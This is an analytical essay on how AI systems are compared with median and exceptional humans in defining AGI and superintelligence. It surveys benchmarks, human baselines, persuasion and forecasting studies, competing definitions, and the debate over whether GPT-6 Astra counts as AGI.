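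Broad faculties may correlate more strongly than single tests do, because each averages over many tests. That would make people who are above the median on every faculty more common. A longer list of abilities would make them rarer. With 1,000 abilities that correlate with one another at 0.5, one person in 1,001 is above the median on all of them.

Burnell and colleagues also consider a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which they say could match almost anyone in the sample. This is also true when each person is compared with the system on all ten faculties together. Only 1% of people can beat the system on a given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on any of the ten. But if the faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so a sample of a few thousand would probably include no one who did.

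Nobody is the best at everything, or close to it. Legg's full AGI would have to match Einstein at physics and Mozart at music, so it would have to equal the best human performance in each field rather than the abilities of any one person. This standard is clear where good records of human performance exist. But it is odd to call a machine that meets it "human-level", because it would be far ahead of every human who has ever lived.

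### Many people working together

Some writers compare superintelligence with groups of people, because humans worked in groups to do most of the things that make us look intelligent. Ngo defines a *(t, n)-AGI* as a system that beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

Genewein and colleagues use a comparison group that is smaller than Ngo's but works for longer. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of human work, compared with Ngo's eight billion. But more people can't always make up for less time, since even eight billion people can't find out within one year whether a new drug is still safe after ten.

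The experts may use only the technology and culture available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues point out that without such a limit, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. People also get better at many tasks as their tools and textbooks improve, so the human standard keeps rising unless it is tied to a date. Fixing a date keeps the standard constant, but a system that outperforms the experts of 2010 might not outperform today's experts.

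Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a superintelligence as a system that does no better with the help of a large group of humans than alone. This could be a much higher bar, because people might use AI to become far more capable themselves. The researchers decide against this definition, partly because it suggests that humans would be obsolete. They think humans would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

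### Time, training, tools, cost and reliability

Even a contest between one machine and one named person needs rules, and Ngo's main idea is to fix how much time the human gets. A *t-AGI* is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A 1-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would diagnose patients and sit exams. A 1-month AGI would supervise large projects and become proficient in new fields, and a 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything.

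A time limit is useful because one system can outperform experts who have an hour but do worse than experts who have a month. However, Ngo limits only the humans' time and lets the AI take any amount. Some tasks also take people much longer than a year, and one commenter on his essay gives the example of becoming a surgeon.

Another commenter objects that Ngo's clock doesn't count what an expert learned before it started. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because of intuitions that took him years to develop. The commenter suggests comparing an AI with someone who starts out knowing only what is written many times on the internet. Ngo replies that a month of new research already counts as a one-month task, and that it is unfair to ask only about what one expert happens to have studied. This seems right about choosing the questions,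 but it doesn't settle how much prior training the human and the AI may each have. The AI also learned from its training data before the clock started.

Tools raise the same problem. A grandmaster who can consult Stockfish plays at least about as well as Stockfish, so "superhuman at chess" already means better than a human without an engine. For self-driving cars, Morris and colleagues think it is more informative to compare the car with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

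Burnell and colleagues say that people and AI systems should be given the same instructions and tools. But if both can search the internet, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues would also evaluate an AI system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator. Barack and Jaegle would accept that conclusion, as they do for Otto and his notebook.

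The result may also depend on cost. Suppose a machine can match a doctor only by using $1 million of computing for each patient. No hospital would use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the computing for each patient would cost about $1,000 after five years. The machine could match the doctor on a normal hospital's budget without having become any better at medicine.

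Finally, the rules must specify how often the machine has to succeed. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system's results on the same task can vary widely between attempts, especially when the task has many steps. Suppose a system succeeds half the time. If its work is easy to check, it can make five independent attempts and will get at least one right 97% of the time. If a job consists of ten such steps and nobody can check any of them, it will complete the job about once in 1,024 attempts. A 50% success rate may therefore be enough for finding a proof that a computer can verify, but not for surgery. A fair contest would also give the human as many attempts as the machine.

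### How researchers have measured human performance

Published human scores often come from small and rather arbitrary groups. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines tests of natural language understanding on which AI systems had quickly overtaken the reported human level, and concludes that the human baselines are unreliable. On one task about word meanings, the human score of 80% came from four people who answered 100 questions each. Four people may be enough to estimate a rough average, but not the 90th percentile.

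Other baselines used 100 questions per task and took the majority answer of five workers. A human score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a system that scores 85% isn't clearly better. Pay also differed, with listed rates including $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. Someone paid the lower rate has little reason to try hard, so a system may outscore them only because they hurried.

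"Human performance" refers to different quantities on different tests. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that some researchers average the scores of several people, others take a majority vote, and others measure how often people agree. Some also give an "expert" score, usually from researchers who helped create the test. Suppose five people each answer 70% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. Their majority answer is right about 84% of the time, so a system that scores 75% is above the average person but below the majority vote. On questions that each person gets right only 30% of the time, voting lowers the human score to about 16%.

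*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement. The standard doesn't specify which humans are the right comparison, but these details would let a reader see which humans a claim is about.

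### What an adaptation theorist could accept

If intelligence is adaptation, a person and a machine taking the same test may be adapted to it very differently. Burnell and colleagues point out that language models take in text directly, while people have to see the letters or feel them in braille. A written exam is therefore closer to a language model's usual environment than to a person's. Burnell and colleagues also require their human sample to have an upper secondary education, which selects people who have adapted to classrooms and excludes many adults alive today.

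People and machines now often compete in the same environment, so they can be compared there, even though a pluralist could reject all of these comparisons and insist on judging each agent in its own environment. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program needs to know which would read the same scans better, however each acquired the skill. The sensible comparison is with the radiologists the hospital could hire, working with the tools they would use in practice. An adaptation theorist can accept the result as a comparison of success in a named context, which is all that the mild reading of the argument requires.

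The theorist has less reason to conclude that the winner of a scan-reading contest is more intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues would say that the radiologist's ancestors adapted to surviving in the physical world, not to reading scans. Wang would want to know how quickly each contestant was still improving. On either view, the theorist would prefer a contest in a setting new to both.

The commenter who mentioned Witten describes something similar. A person who is good at tinkering gets a strange machine, unlike anything on the internet, and spends weeks or months taking it apart and putting it back together. By the end she can answer difficult questions about it in a second. An AI system could have the same machine for the same time, and we could compare what the two had learned.

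The commenter acknowledges that hands might give the person an unfair advantage, and suggests building up a new field of mathematics as an alternative. But that could favour a system trained on most of the mathematics ever published. A setting that is new to both contestants may still be more familiar to one of them, so the theorist would also have to measure how far each had to generalize from what it already knew, as Chollet tries to do with generalization difficulty.

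## What comparisons with median and exceptional humans have found

Most contests between people and AI systems use tasks that humans invented and practised long before any machine tried them, such as exams, office work and political arguments. Few start both sides with no experience of the task, as the contest with the strange machine would. The winner depends heavily on the task, and often on which humans take part and under what conditions.

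### Contest mathematics and programming

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants under 20 six problems, worth 42 points in total. In 2024 a Google system solved four of them, but it took two to three days. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Five human contestants scored 42 that year. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored 42. Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants did so, according to The Straits Times article *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

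The companies reported these AI scores themselves. Xiaohongshu says that companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to answer within a time limit and without human help, and sent their answers to the IMO's organisers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four more models scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself. But according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those answers, and one of the four models came from Anthropic.

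If the two companies are right, their models beat 659 contestants and tied with the other seven. This is a strong result, because the median contestant is far better at mathematics than the median adult. But the contestants are teenagers, not professional mathematicians. Because nobody can score more than 42, the contest also can't show that a machine *greatly* exceeds the best contestants, as a superintelligence would by Bostrom's definition.

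Research mathematics has no maximum score. In November 2026, *AI #196*, a post by the AI blogger thezvi, reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous old conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This is only one commentator's report, and even if it is accurate, a person and a machine achieved the result together, so it doesn't show what either could have done alone.

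In the best-known programming result, OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. Each human team had three students sharing one computer, a restriction with no obvious equivalent for a machine. Newer models have since replaced the ones that took part.

### Professional work and the required success rate

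OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work that professionals in 44 occupations do, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model won or tied slightly less than half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, though all of these models are now old.

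Counting ties as successes makes the model look better than it is. If a model wins 40% of the comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30%, it wins or ties 70% of the time, but the humans win or tie 60% of the time, so the model leads by only 10 percentage points. GDPval also gives the model a complete written assignment, while professionals often have to find out what the client wants.

METR's *time horizons* make it easier to see how often a system fails, which an average can hide. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

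METR fits a curve to each model's results. A curve of the same kind through these two points gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes as

1 / (1 + (*t*/289)^0.585).

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, so the seven seconds should not be taken literally. The horizon shrinks so fast because the model completed some very long tasks and failed some short ones. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, the model was very capable but not very general.

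Newer models have longer horizons. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. It warned that METR's tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably.

### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people of very different skill. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers measured how much further opinions moved than they did after a non-political chat.

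| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

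In this setting, AI was more persuasive than the average person, the average expert and the best individual, though the size of its lead depended on the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues also made 318 estimates for individual people, and none was higher than AI's. The most persuasive person shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the debaters fell to zero. Those limits make the contest fairer if we want to know who makes better use of each sentence, but a campaign choosing between a debater and an AI would have no reason to impose them.

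AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, or about 12 under the restriction. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. So an agent can win at this task without being better at helping people find the truth, because the task only measures changes in opinion.

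In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded, so both AI and the human persuaders mostly failed at lasting persuasion. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

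### Forecasting against tournament humans

The newest head-to-head result in forecasting is close to a tie. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
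| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap between the Pros and the bots is much too small to show that the Pros were better. Still, four of the ten Pros each beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best AI forecasters rival the Pros.

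AI has done better in an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, where bots finished first, second and fifth in September 2026, ahead of hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournament successes to exhibition results. A year earlier he doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close.

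A third comparison uses *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's test. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

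However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares a fixed human baseline with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in late 2026.

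Earlier claims of parity were even weaker. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that most rested on questions whose answers were already known, so a system might have found the answer while searching for information. The Metaculus contests and ForecastBench avoid this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

How AI compares with humans at forecasting also depends on the type of question. An ordinary question might be who will win an election, while a conditional question might be how a particular result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but that experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones. Those experts wouldn't guess whether AI was better or worse than an average smart person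 on conditional questions.

### Average people and top scorers

On creativity tests, chatbots have beaten the average person but not the best people. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Koivisto and Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots' ideas were better on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on a task that asks for ten words with meanings as different as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the average score of the top half of people was higher than every model's.

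Both results come from old models, so they don't show how current ones would do. The comparison with the top half is also slightly unfair to the models, because some people reach the top half partly by luck, and the group's average would probably fall if they took the test again.

Results on ARC-AGI-2, one of ARC Prize's tests, show how much the choice of human baseline matters. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule, which the test-taker must apply to a new grid. Individual test-takers averaged 60%, yet every puzzle was solved by at least two people. A system that scored 80% would therefore do much better than the average test-taker but still fail a fifth of the puzzles that people in the group had solved.

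A group can collectively solve every puzzle even if none of its members is very good. Suppose nine people try each puzzle and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. About 99.6% of the puzzles will then have at least two solvers. "Humans can solve all of these" is nearly true of the group, although each person is expected to solve only 60%.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the next version of the test, puts an agent in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize got the first score with a standard harness that it used for different companies' models. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information a model keeps available as it works.

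ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, which makes sense because a company could otherwise raise its score by writing a better harness. But a person who plays these games also has a memory that manages itself, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with people. The second harness works rather like Notto's notebook. Barack and Jaegle would say that the 99.9% belongs to the model and harness together, and it is hard to see what score the model could have without any harness.

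Even the lower score may not describe the newest systems. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, the latest frontier model in early December 2026 was GPT-6.2 Astra. He thought it had the intelligence but had become worse in many practical ways, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at everything.

There is now fairly little evidence of other tasks on which AI systems still trail ordinary people. In late November 2026 thezvi, who follows the field closely, called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. But he didn't say that the average adult writes better, and his standard may well be good professional prose. Telling the Future reported in August that forecasting agents can't always read web pages that people read easily, particularly pages that use JavaScript. Better access to the pages might remove people's advantage here without any change in the model.

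### Whether trained humans are already near the ceiling

Machines could surpass humans by so much at chess because even the best human players fall far short of what is possible. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that relatively few real-world tasks would be like chess in this respect. They argued that many other tasks have partly random outcomes, which makes some "irreducible error" unavoidable, and that humans already perform close to that limit.

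They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The idea of irreducible error is easy to state for forecasting. A forecaster's *Brier score* on a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If the event really has probability *p* and she says *f*, her expected score is

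*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the second part depends on her forecast. If *p* is 0.7, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. A machine that always gave the right probability would beat her by only 0.01 on questions like this, and noticing the difference would take many questions.

But the size of the irreducible part depends on what a forecaster can find out. If better research could sort these events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.45, the best possible average score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, because some of the apparent chance was due to missing information.

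AI systems are good at this sort of research. Telling the Future describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. It also reports that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take its author a week. A person with limited time could therefore perform nearly as well as she is able to and still be far from the machine's limit.

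The prediction about forecasting has held so far. In the summer of 2026, the Pros, a team of trained humans, tied with the bot team, which had been 20 points behind a year earlier. The tie could mean that the bots had reached a limit they share with the Pros, or that they were on their way past them. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to tell which.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some support for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten that price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The closest were one AI system and the superforecasters' median. Perhaps the price already reflects most of what can be known about these questions. But a market price combines what many traders know, and it could still be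 wrong in ways that none of these forecasters detected. Hindustan Times mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. He may have found real errors in the prices, although the most successful of many gamblers would look skilled even if he had only been lucky.

The persuasion experiments didn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and they often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed both kinds of test in advance, including one in which participants could give up £20. A proper test would have to try to persuade people to do something bad for them, and that would be hard to do ethically.

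Still, the experiments are evidence against the broader idea that trained persuaders are near the limit of what is possible. AI beat even the coached debaters by about four points. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that humans are slow but say speed is irrelevant in most areas. In text conversations about politics, however, nearly all of AI's advantage seems to have come from how much each side could write in the time available.

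*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) claims that both predictions are already being falsified. On forecasting, its evidence is that AI had passed the median member of the public, which doesn't show how AI compares with trained humans. On persuasion, it cites a study in which GPT-4 beat people in debates, as well as suicides linked to chatbots. The deaths suggest that chatbots can influence people against their own interests, but don't show that they do this better than trained humans would.

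The essay has a better argument against ceilings in general. Earlier methods of predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. A long stall can therefore look like a natural limit when it is only the limit of the methods people have tried.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than a person who has its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. That reply isn't quite right, since a person can overrule good advice and make the result worse. We can compare a person who has AI's help with the same AI working alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

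In forecasting, human and AI performance are already hard to separate. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters use language models too, and describes an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older model improved their accuracy by 24 to 28%. The near-tie of summer 2026 may therefore have been between bots working alone and people who had some help from similar systems, so it doesn't show how unaided humans would have done.

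### What the uneven results mean for the four positions

The best evidence for the view that intelligence exists only in relation to an environment is how much the results changed with the conditions. The same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and AI's clear win over the debaters became a tie under a limit on speed and length. But once the researchers had fixed the conditions, they could say who had done better, and often by how much. The results therefore support the claim that a comparison is incomplete without a context, but not the claim that humans and machines have no common measure.

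People who measure intelligence by speed of adaptation will find most of these tests unsatisfactory. A perfect IMO score shows how well a model solves such problems, but not how much training it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring adaptation because its games are unfamiliar, although Chollet would probably say that the features OpenAI designed are priors. The forecasting results partly support Goldfeder and colleagues, since specialised systems lead. But Astral Codex Ten puts general models only about six months behind, so that advantage may be temporary.

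Defenders of a universal scale can't calculate anyone's score from these results. People chose all the tasks, mostly because they cared about them, and nobody knows how much weight Legg and Hutter's formula would give to an olympiad or a fundraising conversation. Those defenders might give special attention to ARC-AGI-3, because a small game with hidden rules is at least similar to the simple environments that count most in the formula, but the comparison with humans on that test still depends on the harness.

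Dominance allows ties, so the forecasting result doesn't rule out a machine that dominates the Pros. A bigger problem for claims of dominance is that the results came from different systems. Xiaohongshu's model took the olympiad, Claude raised the donations, and a hobbyist's bot won the Metaculus Cup. Combining their scores compares a team of machines with one person. Showing that a machine dominates even an ordinary adult on this list would require giving one system every test.

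## How AGI and superintelligence change with the choice of tasks

Someone has to decide which tests count before anyone can give a single system all of them. Some definitions of AGI and superintelligence take their tasks from psychologists, some take them from the labour market, and others refer to all cognitive tasks without specifying what those are.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their tasks from *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory has general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues score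 systems on ten broad areas worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points is an AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
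| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten areas on this list and the same in the other three, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights do affect how far GPT-5 is from AGI. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 44. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the ten scores differently. If we multiplied them and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero, because it can't store memories at all.

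A system can only reach 100 points by getting full marks in every area, whatever the weights. Whether a machine is an AGI therefore depends on the list of tasks but not on the weights, while the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI depends on both.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything between sessions, however many points it earns for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues raise much the same doubt about a system that scores 90 in total but zero for storing memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

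The choice of areas is harder to avoid. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard catalogue of the theory's broad abilities has 16 entries, and that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. If an evaluator added six such areas with equal weight, a system that was perfect at the other ten but had no body would score 62.5 instead of 100. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half of its score for generality to sensory and motor ability, so such a system would get only half of that score.

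An adaptation theorist would object instead to how few points Hendrycks and colleagues give for adapting. Their "adaptation" test, in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt, is worth 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 didn't earn it. Storing new memories is also part of adapting, but most of the remaining points are for things a system can already do.

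The list does have one big advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychological theory fixed the ten areas in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones where its system does badly. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose how to adapt the tests to machines. They also specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and expect different graders to give somewhat different scores.

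### Jobs and profits

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", so customers and employers in effect choose the tasks by deciding what to pay for. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the system must be able to do many kinds of work without a person directing every step.

The charter does not exclude physical work, and including it could change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work. A system that outperforms people at 80% of desk work, and at no physical work, outperforms them at 48% of all work by value, which is just under half and so not "most".

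A machine's success could also change which work is valuable. Suppose that all work is worth 100 and a machine outperforms people at work worth 60, so it seems to qualify as outperforming them at most economically valuable work. If competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, it will be worth 6, while the rest is still worth 40. The machine now outperforms people at 6/46, or 13%, of economically valuable work, although it is as capable as before. An evaluator could avoid this by fixing the date of the prices, much as Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the technology that their human experts may use.

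Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered counting an AI as AGI if it can generate $100 billion in profit. This criterion is much easier to check and applies whether or not the work is physical. But profit also depends on prices and competitors, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used a much more demanding definition in its surveys, under which an AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The list of occupations fixes the tasks, and nobody has to weight them because failing in any one disqualifies the system. If a system could do everything except a veterinarian's job, whether it counted as AGI would depend on whether that job is mainly non-physical.

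Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers whether an employer would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. When Claude Opus 4.6 was a current model, he thought AI clearly hadn't reached that point. He doubts the claim that the models are intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them, and adds that if nobody has built that software, we don't yet have AGI.

### A campaign and a government

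The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This excludes physical work, but the statement doesn't specify who chooses the cognitive tasks or how to test performance on them. What counts as "essentially all" also depends on how we divide the tasks, as with Bostrom's "virtually all".

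A campaign can win support without settling these details, but a regulator enforcing the prohibition would have to settle them. Testing a finished system would be too late, because the prohibition is meant to stop people from building it. The regulator would need to predict from an unfinished project which tasks the finished system could do.

In the United States, "superintelligence" now has an official use that may not require any special ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order applies where legally possible and calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump wanted a term that better reflected what the technology can do. But if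 officials simply replace one term with the other, the new term will cover spam filters as well as the most capable models.

On the same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as a one-page agreement that is not legally enforceable. It calls for companies that build frontier models to introduce controls and audits whether or not anyone has shown that a model has passed a threshold of intelligence, so the companies may not need an exact definition of superintelligence for this purpose.

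### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that it did.

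Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, an AI critic and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). According to Fortune (2026), Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot (2026) reports that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If he based the first claim on popularity and the second on Astra's launch, it is hard to tell what evidence would have counted against either claim.

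Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Forrester objects that several of these criteria describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and that Marcus had moved away from the definition he helped to write. This is a fair complaint, because whether a system passes depends on how hard the criteria are. But Marcus had at least published his list, so other people could check Astra against it.

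The most quoted evidence for Astra was its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which it scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, which runs the test, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was the best model ARC Prize had ever tested. But in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, he wrote that the organisation was not claiming Astra was AGI.

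ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Kamradt is cautious because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which real life often lacks. He also recalls that ARC Prize said when it released the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop likewise wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence of AGI, according to The Next Web (2026).

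This caution seems right. "Any skill" includes plumbing and surgery, so ARC Prize's definition covers physical work even though its test contains none. The same caution makes the dispute over the harness less important than it might seem. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts OpenAI's talk of an AGI era with the lower score, but even an undisputed 99.9% would have shown only that Astra could master games of this kind.

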